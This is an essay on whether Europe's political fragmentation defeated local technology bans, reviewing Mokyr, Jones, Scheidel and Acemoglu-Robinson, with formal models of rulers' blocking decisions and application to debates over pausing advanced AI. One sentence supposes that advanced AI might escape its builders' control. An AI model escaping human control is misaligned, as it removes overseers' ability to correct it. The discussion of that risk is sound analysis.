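# Political fragmentation and the failure of local technology bans

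## What the argument claims

Political fragmentation is the division of a region with shared trade and culture among several independent governments. Europe has been fragmented for most of its history, and some economic historians, most famously Eric Jones and Joel Mokyr, think this made it very hard for anyone there to suppress a new technology. A king or city council could forbid a machine at home, but the neighbours, who were competitors and often enemies, could adopt it. The rulers of a large empire such as China had no such neighbours, so on this view they could stop an invention wherever they ruled. Some people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) now make a similar argument, that if rival countries all want advanced AI, a country that forbids it only lets the others take the lead.

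The argument came from historians who were trying to explain the Great Divergence, the process by which Western Europe became much richer and more powerful than the rest of Eurasia. Scholars still disagree about when it began (proposed dates run from the 1400s to about 1800) and about its causes, which might include coal, geography, culture, institutions or luck. In *The European Miracle*, first published in 1981, Jones (2003) asked why modern economies developed first in a "peripheral and late-coming culture", and looked for something that Europe had and the Ottoman empire, India and China lacked. Rival states were one candidate, and Jones gave them a single chapter. The failure of bans therefore entered the literature as one part of an explanation of growth. The historians worked backwards from the known result that Europe got rich. Nobody began by collecting bans and counting how many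 held, which is what a reader interested in AI would probably want.

Applied to AI, the argument has three steps, and it is possible to accept one without the next.

1. Bans in Europe were local. No government ruled enough of the continent to stop a technology everywhere, and rival rulers gained by ignoring each other's bans.
2. A unified empire had no such rivals, so its bans held.
3. The whole world is now one field of rivals, as Europe once was. A ban on advanced AI must therefore cover all of it.

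Mokyr made the historical part of the argument in *Creative Forces*, a short 1993 essay in the magazine Reason. Mokyr wrote that two threats kept European rulers from siding with the enemies of innovation: a rival might adopt the new idea, and the innovators might leave. Mokyr also argued that under a single world government with one set of laws, technical progress would eventually stop because no outsider would remain to take it up. Mokyr meant this as a warning against too much political integration, but someone who wants to stop a technology can read it as a description of what that would take.

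### The terms

Jones calls Europe's lasting set of rival states, none able to absorb the rest, the states system. Edward Gibbon, the historian of Rome, described it in the late eighteenth century as twelve kingdoms, three republics and a variety of smaller independent states, in a passage that Mokyr quotes in a VoxEU column. The rivalry lasted even though, as Works in Progress' *The entrepreneurial state* points out, states kept appearing and vanishing between 1000 and 1850. The size of the states matters too. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2020) contrasts Europe's medium-sized states with the many tiny, fragile ones of Southeast Asia, which was just as fragmented but had nothing like the same system. The opposite case is a unified empire, in which one government rules most of a civilization's territory. Ming China is the standard example.

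A local ban is a prohibition that covers only part of the area in which people could use the technology profitably. In 1561 a coppersmith in Nuremberg invented an improved lathe. Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, recounts that the city council, under the influence of the metal turners' guild, made the inventor promise not to sell the lathe outside the craft, and then threatened to imprison anyone who sold one. A turner in the next city could have used the lathe just as well, but the council had no authority there. Whether a ban is local depends on where the technology would be profitable, not on the size of the state that bans it, so even an emperor's decree is local if foreigners overseas can profit from what it forbids.

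Economists usually assume that people will adopt a new technique if it passes what Mokyr (1996), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, calls a market test, meaning that it makes a better product or makes the same one more cheaply. Blocking is the use of political power, by rulers or interest groups, to stop a technology that would pass. Mokyr writes the decision whether to adopt as a mixture of three rules:

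G = αG_M + βG_D + (1 − α − β)G_V

Here G_M is the verdict of the market, G_D is the verdict of a body with the power to decide (a parliament, a panel of experts, a court, a dictator, even a mob), and G_V is the result of a vote. The weights can be read as shares of cases, so α is the share left to the market. People who expect to lose from a machine try to lower α and then win under one of the other rules. They have good reason to go outside the market because, as Mokyr (1997) explains in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, a buyer can decline to buy but cannot vote against what everyone else buys. One example of blocking is an English law of 1551 that prohibited the gig mill, a machine for finishing woollen cloth, after fierce resistance from workers in the trade.

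Blocking a technology is not necessarily foolish. Mokyr lists asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons, which both did well in the market, among the technologies whose costs in all likelihood exceeded their benefits. The three steps concern whether a ban can hold and leave open whether it is desirable.

Exit occurs when inventors, skilled workers, capital or production move to a jurisdiction that permits what another forbids. Sometimes the inventor left the country; according to Reason, nineteenth-century inventors often fled for their lives from angry artisans. In other cases, the inventor stayed and the industry grew elsewhere. Barthélemy Thimonnier built an early sewing machine in France and met resistance from artisans, and the machine went on to transform the clothing trade across the Atlantic.

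The last term, general-purpose technology, means a technology that improves and spreads through most of the economy. Steam power was first used for pumps and later drove mills, ships and railways, whereas the Nuremberg lathe was useful only to people who turned metal. The more trades that could use a technology, the more a place loses by banning it and the more a rival gains by ignoring the ban. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil treat AI as the most general technology because machines could in principle perform any task. They conclude that a nation that declines to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind. They wrote the paper for Mechanize, a company that wants to hasten the automation of work.

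### Four things a government might try to stop

Discussions of "suppressing technology" run together at least four activities, which differ a good deal in difficulty.

Stopping an invention means preventing anyone from getting it to work. In a story that Mokyr repeats, the emperor Tiberius had a man strangled for inventing unbreakable glass, because Tiberius had interests in glassmaking. Successful attempts to stop an invention are hard to study, since an invention that nobody completed leaves little trace.

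Stopping adoption means keeping people from using something that already works. The gig mill law did this, as did the government of Tokugawa Japan, which eliminated the production and use of muskets to keep its monopoly on violence. Mokyr distinguishes resistance to something wholly new, where people fear the unknown, from resistance to a technique already tried abroad, where people may object because they have seen what it does.

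Export bans have a different purpose, which is to keep a technology the government wants for itself from reaching others. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad anyway. That is decent evidence that secrets leak, but little evidence of whether Britain could have kept the machines out of its own mills.

Much of the evidence for exit concerns censorship, which is aimed at ideas. Smugglers carried Galileo's banned books out of Italy, and a publisher in Leiden brought out the *Discorsi* in 1638. In *Creativity, Diversity, and Technological Development*, Mokyr assembled a sample of creative people to measure how much they moved around Europe, on the view that their mobility kept any single ruler from controlling them. Evidence about censorship probably overstates how easily a physical technology escapes a ban,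 because starting a factory takes more than one gear from a mill, while a single manuscript is enough for a new edition.

Barnett and colleagues list several failed attempts at control: Catholic monarchies and the printing press, Britain and its machinery, the United States and strong encryption in the 1990s, and the effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In each case, the authorities were trying to contain a technology that already existed. Human cloning was restricted before anyone had cloned a person. Barnett and colleagues accept it as an apparent exception, but they add that one generation is too short a test for a technology that would take decades to produce benefits. AI Impacts, a research group that studies such precedents, concludes in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing spread. A country that copies a technology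 already has the designs and knows that they work.

### Delay and prevention

English Protestants in the seventeenth century distrusted quinine, the first effective drug against malaria, because they associated it with the Jesuits. Oliver Cromwell refused it and died of a malarial fever. Mokyr estimates that such resistance delayed full acceptance of the drug in Britain by half a century. The resistance failed in the long run, but in the meantime it kept people with malaria from getting an effective treatment.

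The debate about AI contains the same ambiguity. When Barnett and colleagues write that bans "only delay the inevitable", they deny that anyone can prevent a powerful technology permanently, but allow that delay may be possible. Many advocates of restraint want only a delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes to halt dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risk. Critics who cite the history of bans against this plan would need to show that bans lapse too soon, not just that they all lapse eventually.

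Whether a ban ends too soon depends on what the delay is meant to achieve. AI Impacts finds that most recorded global pauses have lasted about fifty years, and considers this useful evidence about a hundred-year pause but poor evidence about a thousand-year one. The two sides disagree less about shorter pauses than they seem to. According to AI Impacts, Barnett has argued that regulation through existing institutions might hold back AI research for fifty years, and that only a thousand-year pause would need something more drastic.

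### What would count against each step

The claim about Europe would be in trouble if local bans often lasted. The gig mill is an awkward case here, because Mokyr judges that the authorities enforced the 1551 law until the closing decades of the eighteenth century, and Parliament repealed it only in 1809. More than two hundred years is a long time for a self-defeating policy. (It would be a complete counterexample only if clothiers abroad were free to use the machine and gained by it, and England still felt no pressure to relent.)

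The argument would also run into trouble if governments across Europe blocked the same technology at once, because having many states does not help much when the same interest group is strong in all of them. On Mokyr's account, printers' guilds froze printing technology until the Industrial Revolution, and as late as 1772 the guild in Basel legally restrained a printer from building a heavier press with metal parts. Small states were not reliably open either. The political scientist David Stasavage found that cities that became independent grew faster than others for about a hundred years and then lost the advantage. The Marron Institute's *European City-States and Cardwell's Law* reports his suggestion that the merchants who ruled these cities had put up barriers against competitors. Stasavage's finding counts against a simple version of the argument's first step, in which fragmentation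 keeps each state open. It fits quite well with a version in which each state closes up in time and another takes over, which is closer to Mokyr's view.

To support the claim about empires, the evidence has to show that an empire banned something and that the ban held because no rival stood outside it. Economic stagnation is not enough to show this. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues note that a centralized empire could more easily suppress ideas that challenged the status quo, partly through the civil service examination. But if China's ablest students spent their youth memorizing Confucian classics, technology may have suffered without any official banning a single machine. Evidence that people evaded bans would also count against the claim. In eighteenth-century Russia and Spain, special interests working through local authorities undid the central government's modernization policies,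 and there is no obvious reason why a central ban should have fared better. China was also divided among several states for long periods, which allows a comparison within one civilization. If unity made suppression work, new techniques should have been harder to stop during those periods.

China's rulers had no serious competitors only as long as Europeans stayed away. The arrival of British warships in the Opium Wars showed that whatever technology the empire had suppressed, it had suppressed only within its own borders. Those who accept the argument's third step think every country is now in this position. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* supports this step by arguing that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of technology, because they fear attack or coercion by countries that have it. If that is right, and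 if AI is as useful as its promoters expect, each government has a strong reason to abandon a shared ban. Barnett and Nora Belrose, another critic of an AI pause, have concluded that a lasting ban would probably need a worldwide police state or a global government.

This conclusion would be weaker if governments saw no gain in defecting, or if only a few places could develop the technology. A state that expected advanced AI to escape its builders' control would have little reason to want to build it first, whatever its rivals did. And a ban only has to cover the area where people could develop the technology, which may be far smaller than the world. AI Impacts points out that one or a few companies control several stages of the AI supply chain, and that innovation clusters crushed by regulation typically do not re-form in another country. American rules on nuclear power seem to have slowed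 reactor research globally, even though they applied only in America. In one respect, however, AI is more like Galileo's manuscript than the Nuremberg lathe. AI Impacts acknowledges that it may be harder to contain than reactors, since researchers can work on it remotely and a finished system travels as software.

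## The case that rivalry between states defeated suppression

### From Hume to Scheidel

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made this argument as early as 1742, in an essay on the rise and progress of the arts and sciences. He thought that nothing favoured learning more than several neighbouring, independent states that traded with one another, partly because each would try to outdo the rest. But in the passage that Mokyr quotes, Hume said he would "chiefly insist on" the limit that small territories set on both power and authority.

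Hume used "authority" to mean the influence of anyone whom people have learned to believe, such as Confucius, rather than the power of governments. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Hume on the Rise And Progress of the Arts And Sciences* (2022), he wrote that China was one vast empire with one language, one law and the same manners, so a teacher's reputation spread easily across it. In his account, nobody had the courage to resist popular opinion, and later generations did not dispute what their ancestors had accepted. Hume was describing a shared habit of deference, not claiming that empires stopped inventions by decree. According to AdamSmithWorks' *Institutional Competition and the Scottish Enlightenment*, he thought Europe escaped this habit because the "mutual jealousy" of its states kept them from accepting each other's opinions too lightly. He saw Europe as a larger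 copy of ancient Greece, which seas, rivers and mountains had also divided into separate governments.

Jones, more than two centuries later, treated the rivalry as a lasting system whose costs included wars, protectionism and failures to coordinate. In a later book, *Growth Recurring* (1988), he argued that economies naturally tend to grow but that political and cultural obstacles usually hold them back. On that view, historians should ask why the usual obstacles failed in Europe, which is a question about suppression. Jones doubted that any obstacle was absolute. He called the Indian caste system an "infuriating brake" that could not shut down a source of growth elsewhere in society. Mokyr quotes this and replies that brakes are what matters, because a society with them will develop much more slowly than one without them.

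David Landes, another economic historian, explained China's stagnation more by its culture. Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, finds this unsatisfying because Landes did not examine the different incentives that Chinese and European rulers faced. The Qianlong emperor, who ruled China for most of the eighteenth century, had no nearby rival of equal power, whereas Louis XIV of France had several and would have had to worry about them whatever he thought of new ideas.

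In 1997 Jared Diamond popularised the idea of "fractured land" to explain why Europe stayed divided. He argued that mountains, forests and jagged coastlines impeded the growth of empires there. China is more mountainous than Europe, with 33 percent of its land above 1,000 metres against Europe's 6 percent, but Koyama argues that the position of the barriers matters more than their number. China has one very large area of good farmland in the north, and the states that formed there could add the Yangtze delta and then dominate the rest. Europe has no such core. Koyama and several colleagues simulated this by starting with Eurasia as a grid of small, independent hexagonal states and letting them fight, with terrain and farm productivity deciding who won. A single state always formed in China, while Europe tended to stay divided.

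The most ambitious version of this argument is *Escape from Rome* (2019) by the ancient historian Walter Scheidel. He points out that Europe and China looked alike under the Romans and the Han dynasty. Both empires fell, but the Sui dynasty reunited China in the sixth century, while nobody reunited Europe. Scheidel examines the occasions when someone might have, from Justinian's reconquest of Italy to Napoleon, and concludes that nobody could have succeeded without large and implausible changes to history. He also claims that the other factors popularly used to explain Europe's growth, such as overseas colonies, depended on its political division.

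For the question of suppression, the useful part is his account of how power split up inside each country as well as between countries. After Rome, wealth and soldiers passed to landed nobles, and the Catholic Church took over the supervision of belief. A medieval king who wanted to stamp something out therefore needed help from people he did not control. The emperors of Byzantium, where Roman rule survived, managed the church and regulated the economy. Scheidel thinks a surviving Rome would have done the same, and would never have adopted parliaments, public debt or guilds. (Mokyr counts guilds among the worst enemies of new technology, so the division that protected inventors may also have produced some of their opponents.)

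The old empires are awkward examples of tight control. According to Heller, in *Systemic Inter-State Fragmentation Enabled the European Miracle*, they survived by concentrating resources when they needed to without intruding much on their distant subjects. Such a government could dominate a continent and still have trouble finding an illegal workshop. Koyama, who has argued in his own research that fragmentation was important, finds Scheidel's emphasis on it fairly persuasive, but he concedes that nobody can yet say how much it mattered.

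### Who resists, and why

Mokyr's work bears more directly on bans because he asks who wants them. Almost every new technique makes somebody worse off. The winners could in principle pay the losers to accept it, but Mokyr thinks this seldom happens directly, because the losers are hard to identify and their losses are even harder to measure. Losers who aren't compensated have good reason to organize, and he thinks most people who resist technology are acting rationally to protect their incomes.

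The owners of old machines are rarely the strongest opponents of new ones. When steam power came to Lancashire, the owners of water mills stood to lose valuable sites, but they could recover the loss by buying steam engines, and many did. Skilled workers cannot recover their losses this way, because skills take years to acquire, the ability to learn new ones declines with age, and nobody can sell an old skill to buy a new one. The early factories hired children and teenagers partly for this reason, and older artisans took no comfort in knowing that their children would adapt. Many artisans also disliked factory discipline itself. Owners who do resist often cannot afford the new equipment. Norwegian fishermen in the eighteenth century opposed a more productive method of fishing with multiple lines because only the better-off could afford the boats and gear.

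Some resistance has little to do with income. People may agree that a technology will probably be useful but disagree about a small chance of disaster. In Mokyr's example, two groups agree on everything except the yearly risk of a major accident at a nuclear plant, which one puts at 0.1 percent and the other at 0.001 percent, and they reach opposite decisions. His theory comes closest to the case for AI restraint in what he calls the Pandora effect. Society cannot easily unlearn a technique, so it may make sense to reject one that is harmless today if it is likely to lead, through later techniques, to something worse than the starting point. He allows that we might be better off not knowing how to release nuclear energy, "but this option no longer exists".

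Mokyr suggests that resistance to a new technology is more likely to succeed when the losses fall on a few people who live close together, work in an old trade and have organized before. This rule does not predict outcomes very well. British handloom weavers had as much to lose as anyone in the Industrial Revolution, but their riots in the 1820s did not slow the power loom. Farm labourers did slow the spread of steam threshers at about the same time. The attitude of the authorities may explain more. Mokyr thinks that resistance was common in Britain too, and that the country's advantage in this period was a government that consistently sided with innovators.

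In Mokyr's formula for adoption, a group that expects to lose can take the decision away from the market by demanding that a new technique require a licence or a referendum. This can matter a great deal, because in a market a product that appeals to a wealthy minority can succeed against the wishes of a poorer majority. By 1992, 62 percent of Americans on public water supplies were drinking fluoridated water. The figures were generally lower in western states, which tended to put the question to a referendum, with 16 percent in California and 2 percent in Nevada. Mokyr concludes that democracy and continuous innovation may be seriously at odds, although he adds that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century mostly did worse. The comparison between states is suggestive at best, since western voters may simply have been more suspicious of government.

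Opponents of new techniques can also win so thoroughly that they no longer have to defeat each one separately. This can happen if schools teach children to respect tradition and to regard rebellion as dangerous. Hume made roughly this point about authority, and it applies to any society with schools. Nothing in Mokyr's account of resistance depends on the size of the state, but borders matter because a licensing board, a guild or a referendum decides only for the people on its own side of the border.

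### Why each country stagnates and the region does not

HumanProgress' *Cardwell's Cage and How to Break Free* quotes Donald Cardwell, a British historian of technology, as observing that every nation's time of great creativity has been brief by historical standards. Mokyr named this Cardwell's law and offered a political explanation, which is that each successful technique creates a new group with something to protect. The scribes who fought the printing press in the 1460s lost quickly, but the printers who replaced them became a far stronger lobby against any improvement to the press. Eventually such groups control enough of the rules to stop later techniques.

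*Cardwell Law and the Political-Economy of Technological-Progress* (Mokyr, 1994) turns this argument into a simulation based on urn models. In an urn model, one draws coloured balls at random and each draw changes the mix for later draws, so early luck can grow into a permanent bias. Here the random events are political struggles over innovation, and their results change the institutions. Under fairly general conditions, a single economy ends up in technological stagnation, a state that it can enter but never leave (an absorbing barrier). When Mokyr put several competing economies into the simulation, stagnation of the whole was no longer inevitable, even though each economy would still have stagnated on its own.

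The number of states cannot be the whole reason suppression failed. If, for illustration, an innovative country has a 1 percent chance each year of permanently closing to new technology, it will stay open for 100 years on average. With ten such countries that do not affect each other, the last will close after about 290 years on average, less than three times as long. But if rivalry can also reopen closed countries, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of reopening, then in the long run each is closed half the time, while all ten are closed at once only about 0.1 percent of the time.

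Mokyr recognizes that this requires countries to close at different times. In the Reason essay he compares history to a relay race, in which each society carries the torch until its creativity is spent and then hands it on. He writes that there is "safety in numbers" if the states' institutions are independent of each other. A common religion, ideology or fear could close all the states together, however many there were. He offers the Roman empire as a case with nobody to hand the torch to. He says its own citizens were surprisingly uncreative in technology, and only people outside it rescued it from complete stasis.

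The statistics partly fit the picture of a relay, in which technological leadership passes from one country to the next. *Creative Forces* names Holland in the seventeenth century and Britain in the early nineteenth as leaders that became followers. *The Technological Activity and Competition in the Middle Ages and Modern History*, a study that counts inventions, finds that the growth of British invention had nearly stopped by the first half of the nineteenth century, while it was speeding up in France, Germany and the United States. But it also finds that for most of Britain's time in the lead, the rest of the West together produced more inventions than Britain did. The counts also don't show that vested interests slowed Britain down, and Mokyr himself says it would be an exaggeration to call resistance the most important cause. Some of the countries that overtook Britain had plenty of resistance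 themselves. In Germany, where the automobile was invented, blacksmiths, horse breeders and railway investors formed a coalition to hold it back, and by 1914 the Germans made and owned far fewer cars than the French or the British.

### How a rival undoes a ban

Defenders of the thesis usually have four mechanisms in mind, and they do not all work equally well against the same kind of ban.

Exit is the mechanism that proponents of this argument cite most. If a ruler sides with the opponents of a new idea and threatens the person who had it, that person can leave and take his skill to a rival state. A ruler who foresees this may leave the next innovator alone, so the threat of exit can work even when few people move. Educated Europeans did move. Erasmus, the Dutch humanist, worked in Leuven, England and Basel and spent time in Turin and Venice. Juan Luis Vives, born in Valencia, studied in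 Paris, lived mostly in Flanders and tutored the daughter of Henry VIII. The gain to the receiving country could be large. Cardwell thought that without immigrants such as Marconi and Siemens there might have been "virtually no innovation at all" in late Victorian Britain. Still, the examples of exit in VoxEU are mostly scholars, who could write in Latin anywhere. A master craftsman had more to lose by moving, including his workshop, customers and guild membership.

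A ban also reduces the ruler's tax revenue and, with it, the number of soldiers he can pay. Production and the taxes on it move to places that use the better technique, and a state that falls far enough behind may lose its next war. The economic loss can happen without a war. Mokyr reports that the wool industry in England's western counties, where workers organized well against machinery, lost out to other regions and declined. Military pressure also swayed rulers who had no liking for innovation. Reason cites Peter the Great of Russia and Atatürk in Turkey, who led conservative countries and decided that political survival required more freedom for inventive people. Fear of falling behind also led the United States to spend heavily on research after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. This pressure is probably strongest for technologies that win wars or bring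 in a lot of revenue. When the Paris armourers tried in the 1560s to stop three coppersmiths from making a better military helmet, King Charles IX overruled them.

A neighbour's example can change opinion about a new technique. People who disagree about an untried technique disagree partly about facts, and a country that adopts it supplies some of them. If its workers are not starving and its cloth is cheaper, opponents next door have a weaker case. The French government before the Revolution worked hard to persuade its manufacturers to take up British techniques. But people can draw different conclusions from the same example. According to the sociologist James Jasper, whom Mokyr cites, the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl reinforced both the American drift away from nuclear power and the French commitment to it. And when department stores spread from France to Germany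 in the later nineteenth century, small shopkeepers had seen enough to organize, and they persuaded the major German states to impose a special tax on the stores.

This argument holds only if rulers could not agree to suppress the same things at the same time. Each ruler would have had to trust the others to enforce a ban that any of them could profit by breaking, and many of them were at war. Every country had conservatives, but according to Koyama's summary of Mokyr, they could not coordinate the suppression of new ideas. Authors and publishers took advantage of this. Spinoza's publisher printed a controversial book in Amsterdam and put "Hamburg" on the title page to mislead the censors.

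But European rulers could cooperate when they had a strong enough reason. When the Habsburgs, Louis XIV and Napoleon each tried to dominate the continent, other powers combined against them because a would-be conqueror threatened each of them directly. A heretical book or a new loom seldom did. So the record may show only that rulers did not care enough about most innovations to suppress them together, rather than that they were unable to. They might have acted together against a technology that frightened all of them.

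### One market for ideas

Political fragmentation alone does not explain why Europe did better than India, the Middle East and Africa, since they were also fragmented for much of their history. Mokyr accepts this objection and responds that Europe had many governments but a single market for ideas, in which thinkers competed across borders for followers and patrons.

The argument depends on fixed costs, since writing a book on astronomy takes the same work whether fifty people read it or five thousand. Matthew Boulton, James Watt's business partner, told him in 1769 that Watt's engine was worth making for all the world but not for just three counties. In a region of small, closed states, every innovator would have had a market that small. According to VoxEU, Europeans avoided this because they shared Latin, a classical education and the legacy of one church, and later had printing and a much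 better postal service. By about 1500, borders meant little to Europe's small community of intellectuals. They came to call themselves the Republic of Letters, and their most important rule was that anyone could contest anything. After William Harvey described the circulation of the blood, one English doctor recalled, the schools of Europe first condemned the idea "by a general vote" and eventually accepted it.

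The shared market strengthens each of the four mechanisms. An exile can find work more easily where people already know his books, and people can learn from a foreign success only if they hear of it. The shared market also explains why a local ban on a book could backfire, since the author was known across the continent, including in places where the ban did not apply.

However, the extra condition makes the thesis harder to test, because few regions have been both politically divided and culturally united. Hume's Greece is one candidate. Koyama cites archaeological evidence that the classical city-states enjoyed several centuries of robust growth, and the Italian city-states of the Middle Ages also became rich. Both groups eventually attracted large predatory neighbours, as small rich states do. That leaves early modern Europe as the main case for the theory, and historians designed the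 theory to explain that case. Mokyr writes that conservative forces might have prevailed even there if political and military events had gone differently. People who cite him to show that nobody can stop technology tend to leave this out, though he also thinks that progress may be irresistible once it is under way.

### The knife-edge

In *The Past and Future of Innovation*, his December 2025 Nobel lecture in economics, Mokyr (2025) lists what innovation needs: rewards for original thinkers, a market for ideas that nobody dominates, freedom to move, and a government that is neither too controlling nor too absent. He later includes political fragmentation among his worries, though he still credits competition between nations with advancing science and technology, citing Hume, Gibbon and Sputnik. He calls fragmentation a "knife-edge problem" that can lead to disasters, such as the outbreak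 of the First World War in August 1914. By his count, Europe had only 60 to 70 years between 1500 and 2000 without a conflict that killed more than a thousand people a year.

He already held this view in 1993, when he described competition between nation-states as knife-edged, with stagnation on one side and catastrophe on the other. He called the years from 1850 to 1914 a time of healthy competition and unprecedented technical progress, all of which the war brought to nothing. He thought then that the best arrangement might be a small number of large, open blocs that compete peacefully. If he is right, three or four governments might be enough to produce the benefits of rivalry, but they would also find it easier than dozens to agree on a ban.

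In the lecture, Mokyr also asks whether AI is "the mother of all GPT's" (general-purpose technologies). He is enthusiastic about its use in research and calls technophobia a threat to progress. Yet he worries that technology is now changing too fast for political institutions, which have usually adapted in the past, but slowly. His own theory suggests that rival states would find it hard to give those institutions more time.

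## Models of when a ruler stops blocking

Mokyr's account of resistance explains why guilds and workers object to new techniques. It is less helpful in explaining why a ruler would side with them, when machines that make his subjects richer could also raise his tax revenue, or how much danger from abroad would change his mind. Several economists have modeled this choice. Their models leave out most of what interests historians, but they show how strong the pressure from a rival has to be before a ruler stops blocking new techniques.

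### One ruler and one neighbour

Suppose a ruler collects rents (income from holding power) of 100. A new technology would raise them to 120, but it would also strengthen the ruler's opponents, who would then have a 30 percent chance of overthrowing the ruler. Since an overthrown ruler gets nothing, permitting the technology is worth 0.7 × 120 = 84 on average. The ruler blocks it because blocking preserves the full 100.

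If a hostile neighbour already has the technology, blocking it carries a 25 percent chance of being conquered, so blocking is worth only 0.75 × 100 = 75. Permitting is still worth 84, provided that a country with the technology is safe from conquest, so the ruler permits it. The ruler would still prefer to have no such neighbour and block the technology, which would be worth 100.

The ruler stops blocking only when the chance of conquest exceeds 16 percent. If it were 10 percent, blocking would be worth 90 and the ruler would continue. Even without a war, the ruler would stop if blocking drove abroad merchants and workshops that provided more than 16 percent of the ruler's revenue. Karayalcin (2008), in *Divided We Stand, United We Fall*, bases an explanation of Europe's rise on that kind of loss. Rulers in a states system have to offer more secure property rights than an emperor whose subjects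 have nowhere to go, because they compete for a tax base that can leave.

### Fear of losing office

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, analyze the ruler's choice in much more detail and disagree with Mokyr about why people block technologies. A group that is strong enough to stop a technology, and expects to stay that strong, could let it in and use its power to take a share of the gains. Lost income is therefore a poor reason to block. Britain's landed aristocracy kept its political power and supported industrialization even though it was bad for land values. But rulers who expect a technology to weaken their hold on power may block it, because nobody can credibly promise to compensate them after they fall. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect.

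The model has a ruler, citizens and a supply of possible new rulers. In each period, the ruler first decides whether to adopt a technology that multiplies output by α, a number greater than 1. Adoption costs nothing. The cost of replacing the ruler is then drawn at random, and the citizens decide whether to do it. A new ruler always adopts, because the citizens have already made their choice for that period. Whoever is in power at the end of the period collects the taxes.

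Two more numbers describe the politics. The incumbent's advantage over challengers is μ, and γ (at least 1) measures how much of that advantage a new technology would destroy. A ruler who adopts stays in power with probability ½ + μ. A ruler who blocks stays with probability ½ + γμ − (α − 1), where the last term is there because citizens are readier to replace someone who denies them a better technology. The ruler adopts if

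α(½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

with each probability kept between 0 and 1. The table applies this to a technology that raises output by 10 percent (α = 1.1) when γ = 2. These are invented values, and a payoff of 100 is what a perfectly secure ruler would get from the old technology.

| Incumbent's advantage (μ) | Chance of survival: adopt / block | Payoff: adopt / block | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
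| 0.05 | 55% / 50% | 60.5 / 50 | Adopts |
| 0.2 | 70% / 80% | 77 / 80 | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 100% / 100% | 110 / 100 | Adopts |

A weak ruler must adopt new technology to have a decent chance of survival, and a very secure one can adopt it without risk. Only rulers in the middle block, because they have an advantage worth protecting and could lose it. The simple story about empires doesn't fit this model well, because an emperor with no foreign rivals and no serious opponents at home should be happy to let new machines in. In the model, an emperor has a reason to block only if he fears his own subjects.

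Whether a ruler blocks a technology also depends on how much it would raise output. In this version of the model, a ruler who adopts has at least an even chance of survival (as long as μ is not negative), so no ruler would block a technology that doubled output. But rulers may also have income that the new technology does not increase, such as rents from land worked by serfs. When Acemoglu and Robinson add such rents, blocking becomes more likely, because the ruler has more to lose and gains no more from adopting. A better-educated workforce makes blocking less likely. In the version with rents, blocking can also end without foreign pressure. Rulers who block are sometimes replaced by others who adopt, so output slowly rises, and the taxes on it may eventually outweigh the rents. Acemoglu and Robinson say this may take a very long time.

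The model also includes a foreign threat, in which the ruler learns that an invasion may come in the next period. The invasion is more likely to succeed if the invader is more advanced and the ruler's own country is less so. For the ruler in the middle row of the table, if adopting raises the chance of escaping invasion from 80 to 88 percent, adopting is now worth about 68 and blocking 64, so the ruler adopts instead of blocking.

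However, the threat of invasion gives a ruler little reason to adopt a technology that adds little to the country's strength. In the model, adopting multiplies the chance of escaping invasion by at most α, which is 1.1 here. If γ were 3 instead of 2, the same ruler would be perfectly safe at home while blocking, and the payoffs before counting the invader would be 100 for blocking and 77 for adopting. Multiplying 77 by 1.1 gives about 85, so this ruler would keep blocking however dangerous the neighbour became.

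Russia is their clearest historical case. Under Nicholas I, between 1825 and 1855, it built only one railway line, because the government feared that industry would gather discontented workers in the cities and that railways would let them move around. After Russia lost the Crimean War, Alexander II began building railways on a large scale. In Japan, the arrival of an American fleet in 1853 had a similar effect. The Habsburg emperor Francis I also refused to approve a steam railway, "lest revolution might come into the country", but policy there changed after an internal revolt, the revolution of 1848, rather than a foreign threat.

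These cases support the idea that rulers feared for their power, and show that rivalry can take a long time to make them stop blocking. Russia and the Habsburg Empire had powerful European rivals the whole time. On the index that Acemoglu and Robinson reproduce, British industrial output per person quadrupled between 1800 and 1860, while Russia's rose from 6 to 8 and Austria-Hungary's from 7 to 11. Despite this widening gap, the Tsar did not change policy until Russia lost a war.

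The theory is also rather easy to fit to history after the fact. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute adoption in the United States to weak elites and in Britain and Germany to secure ones, and they place the countries that blocked in between. Nobody measured μ in any of these countries. Acemoglu and Robinson call their readings of the history "necessarily speculative" and ask for quantitative measures of political competition.

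### When the rival is also afraid

The invader in this model makes no decisions and appears only once, with a technology fixed in advance. *Political Competition Between Countries and Economic Growth* (Chaudhry and Garner 2006) instead puts a government on both sides of the border. Innovation threatens the stability of each regime, but blocking it risks falling behind the other country. A government stops blocking when the danger of falling behind is greater. The paper's main result is that there can be "institutional spillovers", in which less rent-seeking (the pursuit of income through political power) in one country affects growth in its competitor. In a companion model, *Do Governments Suppress Growth?* (2007), the quality of a country's institutions determines the cost of blocking. If the two models are combined, a reform that raises the cost of blocking in one country could speed up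 innovation there and leave the government next door with less time to resist.

The same logic allows a much less hopeful outcome, in which both governments block the technology and neither falls behind. Suppose the ruler with rents of 100 has a neighbour in exactly the same position. If the neighbour adopts, the ruler gets 84 by adopting and 75 by blocking, so adopting is better. If the neighbour blocks, there is no danger of conquest, and the ruler gets 100 by blocking and 84 by adopting. It is therefore stable for both to adopt or for both to block, and both rulers prefer to block. Each would need only some confidence that the other was blocking too, not a treaty with penalties.

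That changes if a ruler can profit from being the only one with the technology. Suppose the sole adopter has a 25 percent chance of conquering the neighbour and collecting another 100 in rents. Adopting while the neighbour blocks is then worth 0.7 × (120 + 25) = 101.5, slightly more than the 100 from blocking together. Each ruler now does better by adopting whatever the other does, so the shared ban fails. Rivalry is therefore certain to make blocking self-defeating only when the gain from getting ahead is large enough, and the fear of falling behind is not sufficient by itself. The same condition is central to the two-country game that people use to discuss AI.

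### Competition between cities

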